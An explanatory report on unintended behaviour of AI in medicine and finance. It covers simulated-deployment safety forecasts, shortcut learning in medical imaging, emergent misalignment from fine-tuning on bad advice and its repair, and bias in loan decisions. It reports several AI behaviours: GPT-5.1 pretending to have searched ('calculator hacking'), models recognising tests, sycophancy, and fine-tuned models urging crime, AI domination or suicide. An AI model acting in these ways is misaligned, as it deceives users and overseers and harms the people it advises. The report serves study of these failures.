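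OpenAI has tried testing models in conditions closer to real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older model, removed the model's last reply and had the new model write one instead. Another model then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and its forecasts of how often misbehaviour would occur were usually within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. When a rate changed by at least half, the team predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

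This approach can catch unforeseen behaviour because the conversations were not written as tests and an automated audit looks for anything odd. The team says it would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had carried out a search, but this is one fairly common behaviour, checked in hindsight. The same behaviour also produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast was wrong mainly because the replay did not match the real product closely enough, much as a driving simulator may not match the road. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same, although they were better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

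Another weakness of ordinary tests is that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Replaying real conversations largely avoids this problem. GPT-5.2 classed at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

Testing can still easily miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), plain sampling becomes impractical at probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Researchers can instead split a rare event into a series of more likely steps and estimate the probability of each from a modest sample. For example, if each of six steps has a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened, the whole series has a one-in-a-million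 chance. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tested a related approach on twelve models, looking for prompts that make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources. Its probabilities are relative to a reference set of prompts that the researchers define, so they apply to a hospital only to the extent that the hospital's prompts resemble that set.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's forecasts. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, and requests that reach the model through other companies' software. A hospital that uploads patient records, or a bank that builds the model into its own loan system, would be using it in ways the forecasts did not cover.

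## What unintended behaviour have medical AI systems shown?

Researchers have recorded unintended behaviour in medical AI since the 1990s. In most well-documented cases, they found it in tests, before the tool reached patients. There is less evidence from working clinics, where doctors and software also change each other's behaviour.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Their most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

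Another model on the project produced rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked its doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than the rest.

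The records therefore answered a different question from the one the hospitals were asking:

- What the model learned: P(death | asthma, usual treatment)
- What the hospitals needed: P(death | asthma, sent home)

A hospital that used the first probability to decide whom to send home would have removed the treatment that made it low.

The team assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma rule, and did not use them on patients. It could have fixed this fault, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but nobody could read the networks to find other faults. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same rule but let a person correct it by changing one number.

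Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They used a model that adds up a separate curve for each fact about the patient, plus a few terms for pairs of facts:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to a scale on which effects can be added, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve or surface that a doctor can inspect. The model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843, so on these data a readable model did not require giving up accuracy.

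The asthma rule appeared again, along with lower predicted risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete such a term or redraw its curve, but must first recognise that the curve is misleading, which is easy for asthma but may be hard for an obscure blood test.

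Caruana (2022) later pointed out that the unrepaired model works well for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get. On this view, whether the pattern is an error depends on what the model is used for. Ordinary testing did not catch the pattern because the test records came from the same hospitals, so a model that had learned it scored higher on them.

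The rule surprised the researchers, but their doctors could explain it as soon as somebody asked, so the surprise came more from a failure to check than from any difficulty in foreseeing the rule. It harmed nobody, because the team had a model they could read alongside the accurate ones, and acted on what they found in it.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The patterns in an image are harder to inspect than a list of rules. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana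 images.

A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also did better on the mixture of new Mount Sinai and NIH images than on either set alone, where its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

This is possible because AUC compares pairs of patients. If the ill patient in a pair comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, a network can rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

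The team trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a small metal marker on the patient to show left and right, and its appearance differed between hospitals. But the network did not need the marker, since most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

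To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals caused the problem, the team built training sets that differed only in those rates. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
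| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the networks scored higher on images from the hospitals they were trained on and lower on images from elsewhere. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison because nothing else about the design changed. The Indiana figures are still imprecise, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Part of the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals came from labelling, because the method used for Mount Sinai counted a case as positive when a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

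Testing at another hospital would reveal this shortcut, but not every shortcut. Zech and colleagues mention pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network can learn to detect the tube, and it would do well at any hospital where doctors use tubes, but it might miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

All of this happened on stored images, and no patient's treatment depended on it. The researchers could not easily have guessed every clue in advance. For example, they learned that one department's scanners stored air as white instead of black only when they looked through the images afterwards. But developers have known since 2018 that a network may learn to recognise which hospital an image came from, and the same thing happened with COVID-19, according to the review *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023). Developers who release such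 a model today without testing it at other hospitals are skipping a known check.

### Models that recognise a patient's race

Radiologists widely believed that they could not tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On data from sources not used in training, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.98 for chest X-rays and 0.87 to 0.90 for chest CT scans. It was 0.81 for mammograms, which the team tested only on data from the hospital used in training.

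The researchers then tried to explain the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and build together with only about 0.65. Clipping the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows up, made little difference. In most cases the networks could predict race from a ninth of the image. They could still do so after filtering had degraded the images so badly that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

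Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, describe many such abilities as by-products of training for other tasks. Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so they did not test whether that ability arises as a by-product. They showed that the images contain information about race, but acknowledge that they did not establish any new difference in how well models diagnose patients of different races.

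In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took networks trained to detect disease, froze everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer to predict race, sex or age. It could do so, which means that the networks had learned this information without being trained to. Networks that encoded more of it also tended to treat groups less equally. For example, there was a correlation of 0.82 between how well a network encoded age and the gap between age groups in how often it misclassified ill patients as healthy.

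A correlation does not prove that the networks used the information, and Yang and colleagues say so. Nor is it certain where the information comes from:

- *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) attributes part of it to the way hospitals take the X-rays, and reports that correcting for this reduced missed diagnoses in underserved groups.
- *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound, and apparently did so through other characteristics that vary with race.
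- Gichoya and colleagues, on the other hand, still got good predictions when all the images came from one make of equipment or one hospital.

Methods for reducing gaps between patient groups work better at the hospital where a network was trained than at others. Yang and colleagues closed most of the gaps at the original hospital with little loss of accuracy, either by rebalancing the training data or by penalising a network for encoding group membership. When they tested the networks on images from other hospitals, those that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair at the new ones for five of 16 combinations of disease and patient group. Networks that encoded less about race, sex and age stayed fairest at the new hospitals. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports a similar benefit from altering the training images to make these characteristics harder to detect.

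In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, a lead author of the Yang study, advises hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough. This avoids moving a model from one hospital to another, but a locally trained model can still learn to predict pneumonia from the department where an image was taken. Zech and colleagues had found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's wards from its emergency department without a mistake, and the two had different rates of pneumonia.

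Race recognition is arguably the least foreseeable case in medical imaging, because experts thought the task impossible. Any developer can now measure the unequal diagnosis that may result from it, which persists in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared one such model with qualified radiologists on chest X-rays. The model's gaps between demographic groups were consistently larger than the radiologists', and it missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients. The tests again used existing images, so they measured a risk to patients rather than actual injury.

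### Advice that changes with the wording

A language model's medical advice can change with how a patient writes. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts. They added typing errors or extra spaces, made the tone more dramatic or hesitant, or removed signs of the patient's gender. The four models they tested then recommended managing the problem at home about 7 to 9% more often. A patient who writes badly because of illness or limited English could therefore get less care for the same symptoms.

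In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real. They wrote each case in 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient's background. The models gave more than 1.7 million answers. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income. For some groups of gay, lesbian and transgender patients, they recommended a mental health assessment roughly six to seven times as often as doctors considered justified.

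Some personal details matter medically, so not every change of advice is a mistake, but a patient's income has no bearing on whether a head injury needs a scan. The researchers changed one detail at a time, which made the cause clearer than in the X-ray studies. Developers could have foreseen some of this bias, since the models learn from human writing, but the effect of extra spaces would have been harder to predict. In both studies, the answers went to researchers, not patients.

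### Unsafe plans from models with good scores

Vascular surgeons treat blocked or damaged blood vessels, often urgently. Wijetunga, Wang and colleagues (*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Vascular Surgery Cases*, 2026) wrote 42 fictional cases and asked three models to diagnose each one and plan treatment. A panel of four surgeons and trainees scored each plan and separately judged whether following it could cause serious harm.

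| Model | Mean score out of 20 | Unsafe plans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.9 | 5 of 42 (11.9%) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.2 | 10 of 42 (23.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.2 | 3 of 42 (7.1%) |

The scores are close together and fairly high, yet one plan in seven was unsafe. The differences in safety between the models could be due to chance. Longer plans were more likely to be unsafe, with each extra word multiplying the odds by 1.003. Gemini's average plan was 287 words longer than GPT-5's, which would multiply the odds by about 2.4. That makes sense, because a single dangerous recommendation made a plan unsafe, and a longer plan has room for more of them.

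Mistakes were more common in some conditions than others. Eight of the 15 plans for acute limb ischaemia, a sudden loss of blood supply to an arm or leg, were unsafe. Six of these suggested warming the limb, which increases the tissue's need for oxygen while the blood supply is still blocked. Four plans for other patients stopped all anti-clotting drugs after a stroke, while the patient waited for surgery. A surgeon who knew about these two errors could watch for them, but a junior doctor might miss them if the rest of the plan seemed sensible.

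The study put each case to each model only once, although the models' answers vary, and the panel was not blinded when it marked them. The unsafe plans add up to 18 when counted by model but 17 when counted by disease. The study gives June to August 2025 as the testing period, but Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until the end of September, so either the dates or the model's name must be wrong.

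*Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies of health advice from chatbots and found only one that fully described the version it tested. For the other 136, nobody can tell whether the results still apply after a company updates its chatbot.

Developers and doctors already know that language models sometimes give dangerous advice, so the kind of error in the vascular plans was foreseeable. No patient followed any of the plans. The danger is that a hospital would rely on the average score. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) warns that common measures often do not reflect clinical risk, because false reassurance or a missing treatment can do far more harm than other errors.

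### Benefits in trials, and disappointments in use

Some medical AI helps patients. In a Swedish trial, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% fewer images to read. Results from 2026 indicate that AI-supported screening did not miss more cancers. In the AI group, 1.55 women per 1,000 were diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group.

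A trial like this is valuable even if the model relies on an unnoticed shortcut, because any harm from the shortcut counts towards the result. But the result covers only the patients and equipment tested, and a good average can hide worse outcomes for one group. Such trials are also rare. Hekler and Buettner cite an analysis of 521 AI devices authorised by American regulators, only 22 of which had gone through a randomised trial.

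The best evidence on language models in real clinics comes from Nairobi. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had a tool that checked their decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' own reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study.

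Other products spread before anybody had good evidence for them. Hekler and Buettner give two examples. The records company Epic could sell its model for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) without any prior review. The model performed poorly outside the setting where Epic developed it, and its frequent alarms wore staff down. IBM's Watson gave cancer treatment advice in hundreds of hospitals until IBM withdrew it in 2022. It was trained partly on invented cases and one institution's preferences, and its advice did not suit local practice elsewhere. Trials at a few unrelated hospitals would probably have revealed both problems.

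### What happens when the AI is switched off

An AI tool can also affect patients it isn't used on. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Randomised trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas when AI highlights suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had worked with AI performed without it.

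One study covered four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it for only some examinations. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the whole fall was due to lost skill, about 39 of the 648 patients left with an adenoma that the doctors would previously have found.

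There are good reasons to doubt that exposure to AI caused the drop in detection. The researchers did not randomly decide which doctors would be exposed to AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have contributed. The centres became much busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period (including those with AI) against 795 in the first, and doctors in a hurry find fewer adenomas. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, which is also below the old rate without it. That could mean that the doctors were paying less attention in every examination, or that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill.

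The study is therefore a reason to measure unaided performance, but not yet proof that AI reduces it. Safety researchers had worried about the same effect in airline pilots for decades, so a hospital could have foreseen it and recorded unaided results from the start. This is also the only case here with figures from patients who may have received worse care, although the study did not track whether any developed cancer.

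### How a successful model spoils its own data

Hospitals retrain prediction models to keep up with changes in patients and treatment. But once a model is in use, the new records include the effects of its own predictions. Suppose patients with a certain warning sign have a 30% chance of deteriorating without early treatment and a 10% chance with it.

1. The hospital trains a model on old records, and the model learns that the sign means a 30% risk.
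2. The model raises an alarm for these patients, staff treat them early, and only 10% deteriorate.
3. The hospital retrains the model on the new records, in which the sign carries a 10% risk.
4. The new model no longer raises an alarm, staff stop treating these patients early, and 30% deteriorate again.

In general, if r is the risk without early treatment, t the share of patients who receive it and e the share of bad outcomes it prevents, the records will show

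observed risk = r × (1 − t × e)

With r = 0.30, t = 1 and e = 2/3, this gives 0.10. The better the model and the treatment work, the further the observed risk falls below the true risk. Mixing old records with new ones slows the decline but does not stop it, because the share of new records keeps growing. The asthma rule arose in the same way, except that doctors had identified the high-risk patients without a model.

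When staff respond to a model's alarm and prevent a patient from deteriorating, the case is recorded as an alarm without deterioration, which looks like a false alarm. A hospital that monitors the model's accuracy will then see it fall because the model is working, and may respond by retraining the model, which can make matters worse.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated this loop with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. They set the models to catch 90% of the patients who would have the bad outcome. After a single round of retraining, the models' specificity, which is the share of other patients they correctly did not flag, fell by 9 to 39%. In a real hospital, the size of the effect would depend on how often staff act on the alarms and how well the treatment works. The loop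 is foreseeable because it follows from simple arithmetic, but it is easy to overlook because each step is reasonable on its own.

A hospital could measure the true risk most reliably by withholding the alarm from a random group of patients. Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising care to get better data is usually unethical. It would be especially hard to defend for an alarm that saves lives. A hospital can instead record which patients staff treated after an alarm and account for this when it retrains the model. It then has to estimate what would have happened to those patients without the alarm, including that some would have been treated anyway.

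## Can training on bad medical or financial advice change how a model behaves elsewhere?

Retraining a prediction model on new hospital records can make it fail to flag patients it used to flag. Fine-tuning a language model can have a wider effect. After developers fine-tune one on a narrow set of bad examples, it may behave harmfully across many subjects, including ones that are not in the training data. This is called emergent misalignment, and researchers have produced it with insecure code, wrong medical advice and risky financial advice.

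### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security weaknesses. The users in the examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers gave no warning about it. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

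The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck and what it would ask for if it had one wish. It gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of such questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reuses eight of these questions, including the two above.

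Another language model usually scores the answers, and the standard varies between studies. OpenAI researchers who later repeated the experiment used a stricter rule than Betley and colleagues. They counted an answer only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. An answer that merely expressed a desire for more power did not count. Rates from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

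Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into answering a forbidden request. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains, a misaligned model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help while giving worse answers to open-ended questions. A hospital that checked only for refusals could miss the change. The effect also varies widely between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

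### Wrong advice about health, money and cars

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that training on bad advice had the same effect as training on insecure code. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, it generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling somebody never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones had more technical detail and were harder to spot.

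The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set and gave them 44 test questions. Copies trained on correct advice stayed aligned, while wrong advice caused a similar degree of misalignment whichever field it came from. When asked for quick ways to get money, a copy trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which the graders classed as incoherent and the team replaced with new samples. Even if both kinds of error do equal damage, subtle ones are more worrying for anyone preparing training data because a reviewer is less likely to remove them.

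Wang and colleagues also found the effect without giving the model wrong answers to copy. They used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Misalignment appeared in several fields, even though the reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer.

### A character inside the model

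Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model can already imitate. A language model learns from text in many voices, including those of fictional villains and people who write sarcastic advice. Training on thousands of wrong medical answers could change what the model has learned about each disease, or it could shift the model towards a character who gives bad advice. That shift makes all the wrong answers more likely at once. But the character also has views on crime and power, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

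To look for such a character, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. It had 2.1 million features. The researchers picked out 1,000 whose activity had risen most on the test questions after fine-tuning, and then changed each one artificially. If h is the model's internal activity at a given word and v is the direction that represents a feature, they replaced h with

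h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. The team named one feature the "toxic persona" because the texts that activated it most were mainly quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. More direct evidence came from the reasoning models, some of which wrote that they were playing a "bad boy" or some character other than ChatGPT.

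The experiments with α are the strongest part of this evidence because the team changed the feature and observed the result. But no single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of behaviour. Strengthening the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, which increased with a feature for sarcasm instead. The team also knew what misbehaviour it was looking for, so its search was much easier than a hospital's would be for an unknown problem.

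### How much bad data does it take?

In these experiments every training example was bad, which is unlikely in practice. When researchers mix in good examples, the effect usually shrinks, but they disagree about how much bad data a model can tolerate.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Half of each training set was ordinary chat. Of the six resulting models, only Qwen3-8B trained on financial advice showed a clear rate of misalignment, at 18% ± 8. The other five showed almost none.

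| Study | Bad examples | Rest of the training data | Result on standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | Misalignment appears at 25% bad |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Secure code | Mild misalignment appears at 75% bad |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Bad medical, financial or sports advice | Ordinary chat | At 50% bad, one model in six is clearly misaligned |
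| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Ordinary chat | GPT-4o stays below 0.4% misaligned, even at 90% bad |

Two other papers are less reassuring. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also mixed chat into similar training sets, and found that misalignment persisted. The subject mattered far more than the mixing. Financial advice produced the most misalignment and medical advice the least. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy and safety both fell sharply when only 10% of the training data was incorrect. A bank therefore cannot adopt a single safe percentage of incorrect data as a rule, since the figure evidently depends on the model, the subject and the rest of the data.

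The low rates in the last row of the table are also misleading. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the eight questions with an added instruction to format the answer as a string in the programming language Python, which made the prompt look a little like the insecure coding tasks. GPT-4o trained on data containing 20% insecure code then gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Some misalignment remained with only 5% insecure code.

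The researchers found the same pattern with recipes. In one training set, 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the others were harmless. A model trained on this set gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The harmless recipes had limited the bad behaviour to prompts that resembled the bad examples, and the usual test contained no such prompts.

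### Repairing a misaligned model

Further training on good examples appears to reverse misalignment quickly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code after training on insecure code had misaligned it. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment on the test questions had almost disappeared. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misalignment, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

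Their test questions, however, did not resemble the original coding tasks. When Dubiński and colleagues tried a similar repair with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and honest chat, models could pass the standard test and still misbehave when the prompt contained hints of code. A developer who repairs a model this way needs to test it with prompts that resemble the bad data, but may not know which data were bad.

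Another approach corrects the model while it is running and leaves its training alone. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, found a direction v in the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B that separated honest from dishonest answers. Let ρ measure how far the activity at a given word lies along v, where v has length one, and let m be the boundary between the two kinds of answer. Where ρ falls below m, one of their methods replaces h with

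h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

With α = 1, this moves the activity to the honest side of the boundary, as far from the boundary as it was before. A larger α moves it further. Activity already on the honest side doesn't change.

After the researchers fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%. The method above reduced the rate to 20.8%, and a variant reduced it to 24.2%. Scores on a separate honesty test ended up higher than before the bad training, but about one answer in five was still misaligned. The correction can also reduce accuracy. The variant lowered the ordinary Llama model's score on a broad knowledge exam by about 16 points, while the method above lowered it by about three. Both methods need access to the model's internal activity, so a bank that rents a model through a company's online service cannot apply them itself.

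### Does consistency training entrench the problem?

Developers often use consistency training, which trains a model partly on its own answers so that it responds in the same way to different versions of a question. This saves them the work of writing correct answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani of the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether the method makes existing misbehaviour harder to remove.

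The rate of emergent misalignment fell in 72% of 160 runs. The two methods that worked best train a model to treat a plain question and a slanted version of it alike. Each lowered the rate in 19 of 20 runs, by about 17 percentage points on average.

The entrenchment in the paper's title refers mainly to sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong. A sycophantic model might confirm that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is a consistent behaviour that survives when a model learns from its own answers, while emergent misalignment is more erratic and tends to disappear. On average, sycophancy barely changed in a model that had already had the usual training to follow instructions, the kind of model a hospital would probably start from.

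Consistency training also raised the average score on a test of compliance with harmful requests from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who used the method to reduce emergent misalignment could therefore make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### What a hospital or bank should expect from its own records

A hospital's records contain ordinary clinical errors, but most of the advice in them is sound and the errors are not all biased in the same direction. In the closest experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed material that people had written in ordinary circumstances, including 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions and 6,000 insecure functions from public software.

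Some of these models gave misaligned answers, but they also became incoherent, and good human data had nearly the same effect as bad human data. After the team excluded models that were too incoherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. The toxic persona feature's activation hardly changed. The researchers concluded that this was probably a different effect, perhaps caused by training a model on text unlike its own writing. They did not rule out that more clearly malicious human data could cause emergent misalignment.

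This fits the idea of a character, since a tired doctor's slip does not suggest an intent to harm the patient. Ordinary errors in records are therefore unlikely to turn a hospital's model malicious, but the evidence is indirect because none of the human datasets consisted of medical notes or loan files. Wrong records can also make a model worse at its task, and *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* advises users in safety-critical fields to avoid unnecessary fine-tuning.

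The experiments are more relevant to data with systematic errors. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on 10,000 letters from its advisers, and the only bad ones are the 500 (5%) from a branch that routinely sold customers unsuitable pensions. The poisoned fish recipes had the same structure, so the model might behave badly when a prompt resembles that branch's letters and well otherwise. None of these studies tested such a case. Answers written by another model, or planted by an attacker, could also be uniformly bad without looking suspicious.

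To check for this, the bank could look at where the errors are concentrated, which an overall error rate does not show. It could then ask the fine-tuned model unrelated questions in the format of each branch's letters and compare its answers with the original model's. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which their test questions detected no misalignment, so a developer with access to the model's internals might get an earlier warning.

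### Cases outside the experiments

None of these studies reports emergent misalignment in a deployed model. The closest to an unplanned case occurred at OpenAI, which had trained a version of GPT-4o to answer every request, including harmful ones, for use in its own evaluations. Wang and colleagues found that 7% of the model's answers to their test questions were misaligned. In about half of those misaligned answers, the user had asked for help with an everyday problem and the model recommended suicide, with instructions.

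Nobody had trained the model to do that, and the researchers think the behaviour probably spread from its training to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on harmless human data raised the rate to as much as three times the original, though most of the bad answers were of the same few types. The public never used this model, and OpenAI had deliberately left out the safety training that a commercial product would have. Still, the result shows that harmless training data can worsen a fault the model already has, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model needs to test it both before and after.

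## What happens when AI models assess loan applications?

A language model can treat loan applicants unequally even if the bank never fine-tunes it on bad advice, because it was trained on text that contains human prejudice. Simpler credit models have a related problem, since they can infer an applicant's race from other facts. Researchers have tested language models for both problems by changing the applicant's race, or a clue to it, on otherwise identical applications.

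### How a lender uses a model

A lender usually trains a model on records of past loans to estimate how likely a new applicant is to stop paying. The inputs include income, existing debts, the size of the loan compared with the value of the property, and a credit score, which sums up how the applicant has handled earlier debts. The lender refuses applicants whose estimated risk is above a limit, and may charge higher interest to the riskier applicants it accepts.

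Language models do not normally decide loan applications at present. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), written by two Bank of England employees, reports that language models usually predict credit risk from tables of figures less accurately than established models. They are better at extracting information from documents, so researchers have proposed combining them with established models. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that mortgage firms have begun using AI agents to help loan officers check applications. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys in which 75 to 80% of firms use AI, but that figure covers every kind of AI and every purpose.

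American lenders may not use race in the decision, but race can still affect the result when nobody enters it. Suppose a model adds an amount s(x) to the interest rate of applicants from place x. The average gap between groups A and B is then

gap = Σ s(x) × [P(x | A) − P(x | B)]

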